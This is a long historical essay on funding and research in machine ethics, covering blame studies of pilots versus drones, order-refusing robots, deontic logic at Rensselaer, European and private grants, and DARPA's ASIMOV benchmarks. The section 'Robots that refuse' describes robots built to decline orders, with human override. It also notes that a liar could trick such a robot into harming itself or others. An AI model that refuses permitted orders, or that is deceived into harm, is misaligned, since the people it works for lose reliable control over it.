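Malle and Scheutz reported three further studies in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016). The same difference in blame appeared when participants saw a picture of a mechanical-looking robot, but not when the robot looked human.

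Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky* (2017), applied the question to a military strike, using a story from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and commanders have approved a missile strike on them. Then a child enters the area the missile will hit. Some participants read about a human pilot who had to decide whether to launch, some about an autonomous drone, and some about an artificial intelligence (AI) program. In each version, the decision maker either launched the missile or canceled the strike.

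The first study recruited 720 people online and paid them 35 cents each. Only 22 percent of those in the analysis called the decision they read about morally wrong. Participants judged the pilot more harshly for canceling and the machines more harshly for launching.

| Decision maker | Thought it wrong to cancel | Thought it wrong to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI program | 20% | 28% |

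Participants also rated blame from 0 to 100. Most wanted the strike to go ahead, so they generally gave more blame for canceling. After the researchers removed that general tendency, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for canceling than for launching, and the machines got 7.2 points less. A second study of 549 people compared the pilot with only the AI program, and the difference was 9.6 points in each direction.

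People might blame a pilot and a machine differently because they think the two have different duties, or because they accept different excuses from each. To test the first explanation, the later studies asked participants what the decision maker should do, and only then told them what it did. Support for launching averaged 83 percent for the pilot, 83 percent for the AI program and 80 percent for the drone, so participants saw their duties as practically the same.

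Malle and colleagues concluded that the pilot's orders give him a good excuse for launching and a poor one for canceling, while people seem to see a machine as less bound by the chain of command. In a third study, with 556 people, the researchers gave one version of the pilot full authority to decide. Participants blamed that pilot 8.5 points more for canceling than for launching, compared with more than 20 points more for the ordinary pilot. This fits the explanation, but the difference between the two pilots fell just short of statistical significance.

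These effects are small, and they come only from people who were willing to judge a machine morally. In the first study, Malle and colleagues excluded people who were not, who made up 29 percent of those who read about the AI program and 51 percent of those who read about the drone. They pointed out that most of these people gave the machine little or no blame whatever it did, so including them would lower the average without changing the comparison between launching and canceling. That is a fair reason, but the drone result does not describe the public, because it leaves out half the people who read about the drone.

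The strike studies also undercut the 2015 claim about different norms, though the difference in blame held up better. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) summarized the research as showing that people impose the same norms on artificial and human agents when asked how each should decide. In a paper with the same title, Scheutz and Malle also considered a self-driving car that must hit a pedestrian, endanger its driver or swerve into oncoming traffic, so the question isn't limited to weapons.

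Malle and Scheutz called ordinary people "the likely arbiters" of whether such decisions are acceptable. That prediction may be right, since the public can refuse to tolerate a machine it finds monstrous. But the fact that most participants wanted the missile launched, even though it might kill a child, doesn't settle whether a commander may lawfully or rightly launch it.

### Robots that refuse

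Scheutz's group also worked on robots that turn down orders. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, borrowed an idea from linguistics called felicity conditions, the conditions that have to hold for a request to make sense. Before it obeys, the robot goes through five questions:

1. Do I know how to do this?
2. Am I physically able to do it?
3. Can I do it now, given my other goals?
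4. Does this person's role oblige me to obey?
5. Would it violate a norm?

If an answer counts against the order, the robot refuses and gives the reason. In the demonstration, a person tells a small robot on a table to walk forward. It refuses because there is no support ahead, then walks after the person promises to catch it.

The order of the questions is sensible, because most refusals in daily life have nothing to do with ethics. A robot that says it doesn't know how to do something is more useful than one that tries and fails. The fifth question, the moral one, is much harder to answer than whether there is a table edge ahead. The robot also had to take the person's word that he would catch it. A liar could get such a robot to damage itself or, if the order concerned somebody else, to harm that person.

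IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* contrasted this work with Isaac Asimov's second law, which requires robots to obey people unless someone would get hurt. Briggs and Scheutz called their work initial and demonstrated it in a simple scenario. Most respondents to Arkin's Army survey had wanted a robot to be able to refuse an unethical order, and this work was a first step toward a robot that could refuse one in conversation.

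### Rensselaer's logic

Bringsjord wanted robots to check their decisions in two stages. A very fast check on every decision would detect only whether the situation raised a moral question. If it did, slower and more powerful reasoning would take over. He argued that a robot in war needs this because "no finite ruleset created ahead of time by humans can anticipate every possible scenario".

His example was a robot medic that is carrying urgently needed medicine to a field hospital when it comes across a Marine with a broken thigh bone. The robot has to decide whether to stop. If it does, it finds that he may bleed to death unless it pulls the leg straight, which will hurt him terribly, and it has to decide whether it may cause that pain. A rule such as "deliver the medicine" or "do not hurt our own soldiers" does not settle either question, so the robot has to reason about which rule to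 set aside. That reasoning still starts from principles that people have written down, so the limits of foresight that Bringsjord described apply to the principles as well.

The logic behind this is the Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus, which can represent events over time, what people know and believe, and what they ought to do. Rensselaer's RAIR Lab built two programs that search for proofs in it and a third that translates simple English into it. The lab tested much of this in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulation where a separate program controls a simulated robot.

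One test resembles the wounded-teammate theme in ONR's call. A robot is obliged to help every injured soldier, but it finds two and has only one health pack, which is not enough to treat both fully. If the robot may act only when it breaks no duty, it will stand still, because helping either soldier means failing the other. The RAIR Lab pointed to an experiment by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu, in which a robot with a very simple morality had to choose which of two humans to save, could not decide, and let both die.

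A simple count of broken duties shows why standing still is a mistake.

| What the robot does | A helped | B helped | Duties broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | 2 |
| Gives the whole pack to A | Yes | No | 1 |
| Gives the whole pack to B | No | Yes | 1 |
| Splits the pack, and half is enough | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Splits the pack, and half is not enough | No | No | 2 |

The robot in the simulation first recognizes that its duties conflict. It then looks for a creative solution that satisfies them well enough, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it makes itself choose one soldier.

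The result in the last row of the table depends on what counts as "well enough". Splitting the pack is either the best choice or as bad as doing nothing, depending on how much each man needs, and the logic cannot supply that medical fact. The count also leaves a tie between A and B. If A is bleeding to death and B has a broken wrist, any medic would treat A first, but the robot will do so only if someone has written a rule that ranks injuries. In a true tie, either choice is defensible, and the robot should be made to choose one.

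In one of the stranger Rensselaer demonstrations, the lab built two robots with a desire for revenge, and only the one controlled by the lab's moral logic resisted. Related work concerns a robot that takes an enemy soldier prisoner and may "want" to hurt him. The robot has to recognize that hurting him would go against its own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. The engineers had given the robot the temptation they taught it to resist. Such a safeguard would matter if robots acquired something like vengefulness in training, but otherwise it would be simpler to leave the vengefulness out.

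The lab also worked on understanding speech. If a commander says, "If you need the med kit, it will be at location bravo", a program that takes this literally might conclude that the kit is there only when the robot needs it. The lab's parser works out that the kit is there either way. In one test, two of three robots get a pill that stops them talking and the third gets a placebo. When someone asks which pill they got, the third robot says it doesn't know, hears itself speak, and concludes that it must have had the placebo. The lab described this as a test of self-consciousness. It is better evidence of sound reasoning from a surprising fact, and it has little to do with morality.

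### How far the parts came together

The Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts had promised that the project would end with demanding demonstrations of robots that reason and act ethically as conditions change and goals conflict. Malle had said that his group would study people, the engineers would build a prototype, and his group would then test whether people found its judgments trustworthy and its explanations convincing.

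The published work covers the first stage well and the second in part. The Tufts list has about 50 papers, nearly all from 2014 to 2019. Scheutz and Malle wrote ten of them together, including some on how human norms vary with context and how a program could learn them, so the psychologists and the roboticists worked closely. Judging by the list, both groups had much less contact with the logicians. Bringsjord co-wrote only one of the papers, a 2019 study of virtuous machines. Vasanth Sarathy was also a co-author of that study, and Sarathy wrote most of his other papers with Scheutz. The refusing robot ran on DIARC, whereas the health-pack robot existed in Rensselaer's own simulation.

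Rensselaer's own list of papers includes two from 2015 with Bello as a coauthor, so the official who had overseen the award was also writing with one of the groups it funded. The list doesn't show whether he was still the program officer by then.

The team wanted machines to do more than imitate people. In 2016, Thomas Arnold and Scheutz argued against a "moral Turing test", an idea close to the one the Andersons had used, because a machine could pass by deception or with poor reasoning. They said engineers should instead build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and verify. That position is in tension with ONR's interest in machines that reproduce the variation in human judgment.

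The list of papers runs to 2019, which suggests that ONR paid for the two optional years. The project's page has no final report, so it doesn't confirm the total spent or the exact dates. ONR was most interested in whether people trust a machine more when it judges and explains itself as they do, but the main experiments don't show this. Malle's participants read stories about robots and assigned blame, and none worked with a robot that had moral competence.

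## Who else paid, and how do the sums compare?

A French agency was already funding software that handles ethical conflicts when the universities announced the Navy's $7.5 million grant in May 2014. That September a British research council started a project that included ethical robots, and private donors followed in 2015. Most of these awards were far smaller than the Navy's. The next award of similar size came from the Pentagon again, in 2024, when its research agency DARPA hired companies to work out how to measure the ethics of autonomous weapons.

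### Europe

The European Commission paid for ETHICBOTS, a project on the ethics of robots, software agents and bodily implants. It ran from 1 November 2005 to 30 April 2008, according to Fraunhofer's *Emerging Technoethics of Human Interaction with Communication, Bionic and Robotic Systems*, so it overlapped with the Andersons' first NSF award. The University of Naples led nine partners from five countries, including a theological institute in Lugano. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists the project as a "coordination action". The partners planned workshops, training and a shared store of knowledge, but no robot. CORDIS does not list how much the Commission paid.

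Most of ETHICBOTS concerned what people should build, which is not machine ethics in the strict sense. The partners asked how joining people to machines might affect human identity, who would suffer discrimination, and who would be responsible for warlike uses of the technology, including unintended ones. They also hoped to turn attention "from limitation to encouragement" of responsible research, much as Lin and colleagues did for military robots three years later.

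The French National Research Agency (ANR) paid for a project much closer to the Navy's subject, called ETHICAA. ANR's *Ethics and Autonomous Agents* gives the award as 993,788 euros over 48 months from January 2014. Grégory Bonnet, of a computing laboratory in Caen, coordinated the project, which had six partners, including the aerospace laboratory Onera and a private company. The project's own page, *French National Research Agency Funding*, gives the duration as 55 months, so it probably got an extension.

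Bonnet's team thought that earlier researchers had mostly offered recommendations or wired fixed principles into machines. They saw no way to rank one ethical principle above the rest, and they doubted that a general rule could assess each particular situation. They therefore concentrated on ethical conflicts, which they defined as cases with no good way out, where a machine should at least weigh the arguments and values on each side before it decides. The Navy's call had asked for cases of the same kind. ETHICAA's plan had three steps:

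1. Represent several ethical principles in the machine, along with a way to assess the situation.
2. Detect when the principles conflict.
3. Combine the principles to reach a decision.

The team also looked for conflicts in more places than the American projects had. A conflict could arise inside one machine, between a machine and the principles of the system it belongs to, between a machine and a person, or between several machines. One test case was a drone that software and a human operator fly together. The other was a social network in which each user's software agent manages that user's privacy settings. If one user wants to post a group photograph and another wants to keep their face private, their agents have to resolve the conflict. Bonnet reported 15 papers at international meetings and 11 at French ones, along with several models of agents with built-in moral rules, but his summary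 describes no finished robot.

The British project was Verifiable Autonomy, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded from September 2014 to March 2019, according to the University of Liverpool. Liverpool led the project, working with Sheffield and the Bristol Robotics Laboratory to build autonomous systems that engineers can verify as correct. Bristol's share was to build robots that behave ethically, according to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*. Alan Winfield, whose robot hesitated over which of two humans to save, worked at the Bristol laboratory. Bringsjord's robot needs a proof for each action when it is about to act, while engineers who verify a program try to show in advance that it will behave properly in every situation their model covers.

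Later European awards were more scattered. The French agency ANR lists a grant of 149,825 euros, for three years from September 2016, to a group led by Ebru Dogan at the transport institute VEDECOM. The group proposed ethical principles for automated vehicles and asked people whether they found the results acceptable. The regional government of Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes paid for work on software agents that learn ethics together with people, described in LIRIS's *EthicsAI*. In Britain, EPSRC (2021) offered up to £3 million for up to four grants on responsibility in autonomous systems, a related subject that mostly concerns the people who must answer for a machine.

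### Private donors

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in Boston, ran the first large private program. In January 2015 it published an open letter that called for research to keep artificial intelligence safe and beneficial. Elon Musk responded by pledging $10 million, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended another $1,186,000. The institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million for up to three years. It later put the total at $6.5 million.

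Little of that money went to machine ethics under its own name. Three projects clearly qualify or come close:

- Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist then at Duke University, received $200,000 to build a system that makes plausible moral judgments.
- Another team proposed to give planning software a set of social norms that it would not knowingly violate.
- Wendell Wallach received $180,000 for workshops at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, to bring together researchers who were working on parts of the problem without knowing of each other.

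Conitzer and his Duke colleague Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected to software that judges actions only by their consequences, and wanted to add rights, roles, promises and motives. To find out which features matter and how much, they planned to read moral philosophy, survey ordinary people, and apply machine learning to the answers. They would then combine the results with social choice theory, the mathematics of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Unlike the Andersons, who had taken their answers from ethicists, Conitzer's team wanted to take a large part of theirs from the public. One product, listed in Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*, was a game about which patient should get a kidney.

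Conitzer's later funding moved away from ethical machines. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave the Duke group $205,147 for a project whose title, as recorded in Duke Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, was about using artificial intelligence to improve human moral judgment. When Conitzer moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 2022, two donors gave $3.5 million, more than 17 times his first grant for machine ethics, for a laboratory on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

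Much of the institute's other money went to what people now call AI safety, which is hard to separate from machine ethics. Owain Evans proposed software that infers what people value from their imperfect choices. Paul Christiano wanted a system to act as its human operator would have acted if asked. Both were trying to make a machine's own behavior acceptable to people, which is the definition of machine ethics, though neither would probably have used the name. The private contribution in 2015 was a few hundred thousand dollars if machine ethics is defined narrowly and several million if it includes this kind of work.

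### Papers without a grant

Much of the early work in machine ethics had no agency funding. The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published a special issue on the subject in 2006, and at least two of its papers came from groups with federal money. The Andersons and Armen had their NSF award, and the Air Force Research Laboratory supported Bringsjord's group. Philosophers wrote most of the other papers, including Moor's on the kinds of ethical agents and Allen, Wallach and Smit's argument for the field.

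Philosophers seldom need grants to write papers because universities already pay for their time. Universities therefore helped fund machine ethics too, but they did so through salaries, which appear in no list of awards. Estimating how much of the literature was written without outside funding would require checking each paper's acknowledgments, and a missing acknowledgment would show only that the author named no sponsor.

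### DARPA's program to measure ethics

In 2014 Arkin listed the measurement of a machine's ethical performance as an open research question. DARPA called for proposals to work on that question on 25 January 2024, in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The acronym matches the surname of Isaac Asimov, the novelist whose laws of robotics Lin and colleagues had criticized in detail.

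The contractors are supposed to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to act in it. To do this, they build simulations in which they can make a scenario steadily harder. With a scenario like Arkin's convoy, a tester could move the taxi closer to the target, then add a second taxi, then make the drone's cameras less reliable, and record when the drone starts making mistakes. The resulting scale is modeled on technology readiness levels, which engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how close an invention is to practical use.

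In December, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts. Six went to companies: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, and Systems & Technology Research. The seventh went to the University of New South Wales in Australia, whose partner is Arizona State University, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). None of the universities that led the earlier Army and Navy projects received one of the seven, though some of their researchers may be advisers or subcontractors. The only published amount is CoVar's $8 million, reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, in a program of two phases and 24 months. That is more than the Navy committed to moral competence over five years.

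DARPA emphasized that the program builds no weapons and designs no algorithms for them, and it promised to make the work public. T. J. Klausutis, the program manager, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

I think the doubt is justified. DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles that guide military personnel in operations, and it makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the program. A weapon could therefore score well by faithfully carrying out a bad intention. Arkin's governor had a similar weakness, since it would enforce bad rules of engagement, but people would be much more likely to take a high score on a government benchmark as general proof of good conduct. DARPA does have an advisory group on ethical, legal and social questions, which may continue to pay attention to that problem.

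The 24 months should end around the end of 2026. In January 2026, DARPA's official program page, *ASIMOV*, still described the benchmarks as forthcoming. In May, *REBAR* (2026) proposed a "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness". Its acknowledgment thanks DARPA without naming a program, but its subject matches ASIMOV's so closely that it is probably a product of that program.

In July 2026 the Defense Department was rewriting its policy on autonomous weapons under an order from President Trump, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. How much a benchmark matters will probably depend on what the new policy requires testers to show.

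Lin and colleagues had suggested judging the military's commitment by what it spends on robot ethics. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports that the Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026. CoVar's whole contract, at $8 million, is 0.06 percent of that. Foundation, a start-up that builds armed humanoid robots, says it has a $24 million Pentagon contract, three times the size of CoVar's. Studying the ethics of a drone costs less than buying one, so a small share was to be expected, but even if all seven contractors received as much as CoVar, the total of $56 million would be about 0.4 percent of one year's request.

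### Company money

Companies now do some of this research themselves, and their spending is much harder to trace than a grant. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a robot safety benchmark also called ASIMOV but unrelated to DARPA's. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes a part of it made up of ethical dilemmas. A language model starts with a rule, invents a situation that tests it, and turns the situation into a question with two possible answers. The model then uses the question to amend the rule to cover more cases, and the question becomes part of the benchmark. GenEth, the Andersons' program, refined its rules from cases in a similar way, but an ethicist had to supply the cases.

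Most of the newer version of the test concerns physical safety, such as whether a robot respects limits on force and reach. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all broke at least 30 percent of such constraints when they had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced all three. According to the same paper, Google included a further version of the test in its Gemini Robotics 2 release on 30 July 2026. Much of what universities once studied as machine ethics may now happen inside product testing. The public sees the results of that testing only if the company publishes them, and rarely sees a budget.

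### The sums

Each yearly average below is the total award divided by its length in years. Awards for "up to" three years count as three-year awards.

| Payer and main recipient | Years | Total | Yearly average | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, University of Hartford | 2005–2006 | $110,631 | $55,316 | First programs that compute ethics |
| European Commission, University of Naples | 2005–2008 | Unknown | Unknown | Ethics of joining people and machines |
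| Army Research Office, Georgia Tech | 2006–2009 | $300,000 | $100,000 | Armed robots that obey the laws of war |
| Office of Naval Research, California Polytechnic | Awards of 2007 and 2008 | Unknown | Unknown | Study of military robots |
| NSF, University of Hartford | 2011–2015 | $76,243 | $20,331 | Tool for deriving ethical principles |
| ANR, Caen | 2014–2017 | €993,788 | €248,447 | Ethical conflicts among machines and people |
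| NSF, University of Hartford | From about 2014 | Unknown | Unknown | Eldercare robot |
| Office of Naval Research, Tufts | 2014–2019 | $7,500,000 | $1,500,000 | Moral competence in robots |
| EPSRC, Liverpool | 2014–2019 | Unknown | Unknown | Verified autonomy, including ethical robots |
| Future of Life Institute, Duke | From 2015 | $200,000 | $66,667 | System that makes moral judgments |
| Future of Life Institute, Wendell Wallach | From 2015 | $180,000 | $60,000 | Workshops on control of autonomous machines |
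| ANR, VEDECOM | 2016–2019 | €149,825 | €49,942 | Ethical principles for automated vehicles |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation, Duke | From 2018 | $205,147 | Unknown | AI to improve human moral judgment |
| DARPA, CoVar | 2024–2026 | $8,000,000 | $4,000,000 | Benchmarks for the ethics of weapons |
| DARPA, six other contractors | From 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | The same |

The Navy's 2014 grant of $7,500,000 was 25 times the Army's $300,000 grant and about 40 times the first two Hartford awards combined ($186,874).

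These ratios are correct but exaggerate the difference between one researcher's resources and another's. The Navy's money covered five years and the Army's three, so the yearly ratio is 15 to 1. The Navy's money also went to five universities. An equal split would have given each $300,000 a year, three times what Arkin had. If the three universities that did most of the work had split all of it equally, each would have had $500,000 a year, five times what Arkin had. Prices also rose by about a sixth between 2006 and 2014, which narrows the gap a little more.

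Totals from different funders also don't measure the same thing. An American grant usually includes the university's overhead, which can take a third of the money. The British council's 2021 call covered 80 percent of each project's full cost, so a grant of £750,000 would have supported about £940,000 of work. Nearly all of the cost is researchers' time, and Malle and colleagues paid the participants in their first drone study a total of only $252.

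Some of the $7.5 million also paid for research that has little to do with morality, such as parsing a commander's sentence about a med kit, while the Hartford awards went almost entirely to machine ethics.

Defense's share of the money matters most for a claim about military influence, and it varies greatly with what one counts. Among American federal awards of known size up to 2014, defense agencies supplied $7.8 million out of about $7.99 million, or 98 percent. Adding the French grant, worth about $1.35 million at the exchange rate of the time, lowers the share to 84 percent. Through the end of 2013, before the Navy's large grant and the French one, defense supplied $300,000 out of $486,874, or 62 percent. Arkin's Navy money and the unknown amounts for California Polytechnic would raise that last figure. For most of the field's first decade, then, the known military and civilian sums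 were of the same order of magnitude, and a single award, the Navy's large grant, produced the imbalance at the end of it.

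## Did defense money change the questions researchers asked?

By 2014 the Army and Navy had supplied nearly all the known federal money for machine ethics, and their awards made the laws of war and commanders' responsibility leading topics. But no researcher in this history clearly gave up a question to please a military sponsor, and the largest Navy award paid for a great deal of work on everyday morality.

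### What would count as a change

Sponsors may have changed the minds of individual researchers, or only the mix of questions studied in the field. Suppose eight people want to work on ethical care robots and two on ethical armed robots. If a defense office funds both of the two and a civilian agency funds only two of the eight, half the funded research concerns armed robots, even though nobody has changed their mind.

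Selection means that agencies fund researchers who are already interested in a question. If selection explains an award, the winner's earlier papers or talks should contain that question.

Adaptation means that researchers change their questions to suit the sponsor. The best evidence for it would be the same researcher asking different questions under different sponsors, or dropping a subject when the money stops.

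If a program officer set the agenda by deciding which questions to invite, those questions should appear in the officer's writing or the call for proposals before they appear in the funded researchers' work.

The three can operate together. An officer may write a call that attracts people who already care about the subject, and they may then adjust their plans to fit it. A proposal alone cannot show which of the three were involved, because an applicant who has cared about war crimes for years and one who took up the subject last month will open their proposals in much the same way.

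### The dispute over physics

Historians have debated the same question about American physics. Forman (1987), in *Behind Quantum Electronics*, argued that between 1940 and 1960 military money shifted the field from understanding nature toward techniques and devices that the armed services could use. In his view, physicists went along with this while believing that they still chose their own problems. Kaiser (2020), citing Forman in *Physics in the 20th Century*, a lecture for MIT students, reports that the military supplied 96 percent of research funds for academic physics in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

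Daniel Kevles, who wrote a standard history of American physicists, replied to Forman in 1990. He objected that Forman assumed physics had strayed from a proper course, when what physicists study has always depended on the society around them. He also stressed that physicists had helped shape defense policy, and that military offices had paid for much research with no obvious use in war.

The invention of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Charles Townes thought of it in 1951 while he was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves. He also wanted such waves for his own research on molecules. The episode can therefore be cited in support of either Forman or Kevles, depending on whether one emphasizes the Navy's involvement or Townes's own research.

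Forman's figures on the military's share of funding are a poor model for machine ethics, because defense's share was just as high there by 2014 but only as the result of a single award. His other test, which compares the content of the research with the sponsor's needs, works better because the abstracts and reports are public.

Kevles's objection implies that one needs a baseline for what researchers would have done with other money. Physics offers hardly any. According to *Physics between War and Peace*, no aspect of science funding remained unchanged after the Second World War, so there was no unaffected group of physicists to compare with the rest. Machine ethics does have a comparison group, since the NSF funded the Andersons in the same decade in which the Army funded Arkin. But there are very few teams, and they differ in more than their sponsors. A contrast between Arkin and the Andersons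 may come from the Army's funding, or from Arkin being a roboticist and Susan Anderson a philosopher.

### Comparing the projects

| Project and sponsor | Setting | Source of the norms | May the machine refuse an order? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford, NSF | Medicine and eldercare, later driving too | Cases on which ethicists agree | The 2005 and 2011 abstracts do not mention orders | The machine, in the 2005 abstract |
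| Georgia Tech, Army | Battlefield | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Yes, but two people can overrule it | The person who accepts responsibility, and possibly the designers |
| California Polytechnic, Navy | Battlefield | Laws of war for now, a warrior code later | Left open | Left open |
| Tufts, Navy | Homes, mines, rescues and battlefields | Mostly the norms of ordinary people | Yes | The team measured whom people blame |

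The Andersons turned to eldercare only after their first award from the National Science Foundation. The foundation's abstract for that award included the hope that ethical machines would take over "subservient, dangerous, or undesirable tasks". Lin and colleagues noted that the Defense Department wanted robots for similar jobs, those that were "dull, dirty, and dangerous". The civilian and military arguments for having the machines were much the same.

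Lin and colleagues chose to write about armed robots because these raised the most serious questions of life and death. They left out medical robots, including one with military support that carries wounded soldiers out of combat. Six years later the same Navy office funded the Tufts team, whose examples include a man in pain at home and a repair robot in a mine. Judging by the titles of the papers on the team's project page, only "AI in the Sky" concerns a lethal strike, while others deal with the care of older adults, consent and touch.

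Two awards from the same office therefore differ in setting about as much as the Army's project differs from the NSF's. French researchers with civilian money also chose a drone as one of their two test cases. Neither would be expected if defense money determined the setting.

The Hartford, Georgia Tech and Tufts teams all wanted norms they would not have to argue about. The Andersons began with medicine for that reason. Arkin gave nearly the same reason for choosing war in an interview with Ubois (2008), saying he preferred a warfare robot to a babysitter robot "because the law is clear". He added that understanding what is going on in a battle was still the hard part.

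So the wish for settled norms came from the researchers, whichever kind of sponsor they had. It is less clear that Arkin's reason explains his choice. A roboticist who wanted clear rules could have chosen medicine, as the Andersons had. But Arkin had spent his career around the Army and Navy, and his colleagues there already used the laws of war.

The Tufts team used a broader standard, the "laws and societal conventions" of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's announcement, and surveyed ordinary people to learn what those conventions were. Civilian-funded researchers also moved toward using public opinion. In the conversation that Anderson and colleagues published in 2021, Susan Anderson accepted that majority opinion should help decide what driverless cars do in deadly emergencies, partly because it might "placate the public's concerns" about the cars.

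Arkin's design allowed a robot to refuse an order, even though an army depends on obedience and its researchers might be expected to avoid the subject. In *Military robotics and the robotics community's responsibility*, he listed the military's "possible reluctance" to let robots refuse an order among the arguments against his own position. His design also let two people override a refusal. The override may have been a concession to the sponsor, but a careful engineer would also want one in a machine that can misjudge a situation.

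Lin and colleagues listed a robot's refusal of "an otherwise-legitimate order" as a worry, and the Tufts group studied refusal. In 2014, the year the universities announced the Navy award, Briggs and Scheutz published two papers on how people react to robots that protest or show distress. Experiments take time to run and publish, so they had probably begun this work before the grant. If so, the Navy chose researchers who already had this interest, rather than the researchers changing their questions to suit the Navy.

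The Andersons did not face the issue in the same form, because orders matter less in a nursing home than in a platoon. Michael Anderson has since criticized Asimov's laws for requiring "slave-like obedience". On this point, military work made researchers ask a question they had been able to pass over in civilian work.

In the 2005 abstract that the NSF published, the Andersons and Armen argued that as machines take on more responsibility, "an equal measure of accountability" must go to the machines, but they did not explain how to hold a program to account.

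In his final report to the Army, Arkin promised that "accountability is engineered into these systems from the onset", meaning that a named person must accept responsibility before the robot can act. He told Ubois that this did not absolve the designers. An army has a practical reason to want such an arrangement, since courts try people, not robots, for war crimes. Yet in the Army's survey, forty percent of respondents said that an autonomous robot would itself bear significant responsibility for its lethal errors, though they blamed the robot less than any human party.

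The research reflects the sponsor's needs most clearly here. But the contrast with the Hartford project may also reflect loose wording in an early abstract. In 2021 Susan Anderson said that humans would be responsible for driverless cars, because humans had given the cars their rules.

### Arkin and the Army

Arkin is the best test of whether researchers changed their questions to suit sponsors, because he worked for many sponsors and talked about them openly. The simplest argument that he didn't is that he brought the idea of an ethical robot to the Army himself. He told Ubois that several things had led him to the idea before there was any grant, including an invitation to the first international workshop on robot ethics, held in Italy in 2004, and the chance to create a course on robots and society.

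He also saw a video of an Apache helicopter attacking suspected insurgents who were planting bombs. He thought the first two killings were lawful, but what followed seemed to verge on violating the Geneva Conventions. No robot was involved, but he could see that one might have been. He raised the matter with his sponsors.

When he then raised ethics at the Army's planning meeting, officials encouraged him to send in a proposal. Here the researcher influenced the agency, much as Kevles had said physicists did when they advised the government.

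The 2006 grant cannot have caused Arkin's interest, which came before it, but about twenty years of earlier defense grants may have helped to cause it. Arkin described himself to Ubois as a "normal American professor in robotics", with considerable Defense Department funding since the start of his career. Even the video came to him after discussions with military colleagues.

His other work is stronger evidence for adaptation. Arkin, in *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist*, set out three moral problems from his own career, and each arose from a different line of research:

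- For the Army, he asked how autonomous weapons could be made to follow the laws of war.
- For Sony, where he had been a consultant for nearly ten years, he worked on robot pets that encourage owners to forget that they are machines. He asked whether this wronged lonely old people by cutting them off from reality.
- In manufacturing and shipyards, he asked what a roboticist owes to the workers whom robots replace. He said this one had caused him more soul-searching than the other two.

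Ronald Arkin's ethical questions came from the applications he worked on, and funding mostly determined those applications. After his work for the military, he used NSF money to ask how a robot could protect a patient's dignity. If he had never worked for the military, he would probably have written less about the Geneva Conventions and more about robot dogs.

The underlying problem changed much less. In both the Army project and the later health-care project, he wanted a robot to keep within human norms, and he reused simulated guilt from the first project in the second. The sponsor therefore seems to have determined the setting he studied more than the question he asked. The setting still affects the answer, because a health-care robot doesn't need a rule about how many bystanders it may kill.

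### Bello and the Navy's agenda

Paul Bello oversaw the call that led to the Tufts project, so he certainly helped set the research agenda, but he steered it in an unexpected direction. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, a set of undated slides from his time at ONR, he wrote that targeting was not the end of the discussion, "nor should it be the focus". He listed disaster relief, search and rescue, surveillance and medical robots as other military uses.

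He also criticized work like Arkin's. Under the heading "State of the Art" he called attempts to code regulations, rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict "point solutions", meaning answers to narrow problems, and wrote that none of them showed anything like "general moral competence or commonsense". He wanted moral psychologists, neuroscientists and experimental philosophers to study how people make moral judgments. He credited Malle for one slide, about blame. The Tufts team included Malle, a psychologist, had an experimental philosopher among its consultants, and used "moral competence" in its project title.

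In the slides, Bello also gave a military justification, writing that his research vision "responds directly" to the Defense Department's "newly issued" directive on autonomous weapons, which dates from November 2012. But ONR had asked for white papers on the moral cognition topic by 9 October of that year, so it had published the call before the directive was issued. Bello may have known of a draft. Even so, he had been publishing on ethical robots with Bringsjord since 2006, and program officers, like grantees, have to explain why their subject matters to the Navy. He probably already wanted to fund this science and then found a good military reason for it.

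The 2012 call is the best evidence that defense money changed the field's questions. A scientist with firm views on what machine ethics lacked offered millions of dollars to people who would supply it, and a team that included his former coauthor won. No civilian official had a comparable budget for the subject. But he moved the questions away from the laws of war and toward the ordinary morality of blame, excuses and explanation, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of military research would predict.

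Research that seems unrelated to war may still have military uses. Connecticut Public (2014) reported a story from the military analyst P. W. Singer about a researcher who had a Navy contract for a baseball-playing robot and said his work had nothing to do with war. Singer pointed out that catching a fly ball resembles intercepting a missile. Similarly, a robot that can decide when to give a drug to someone in pain may one day serve as a combat medic, and one that can explain why it broke a rule may be used to explain an air strike.

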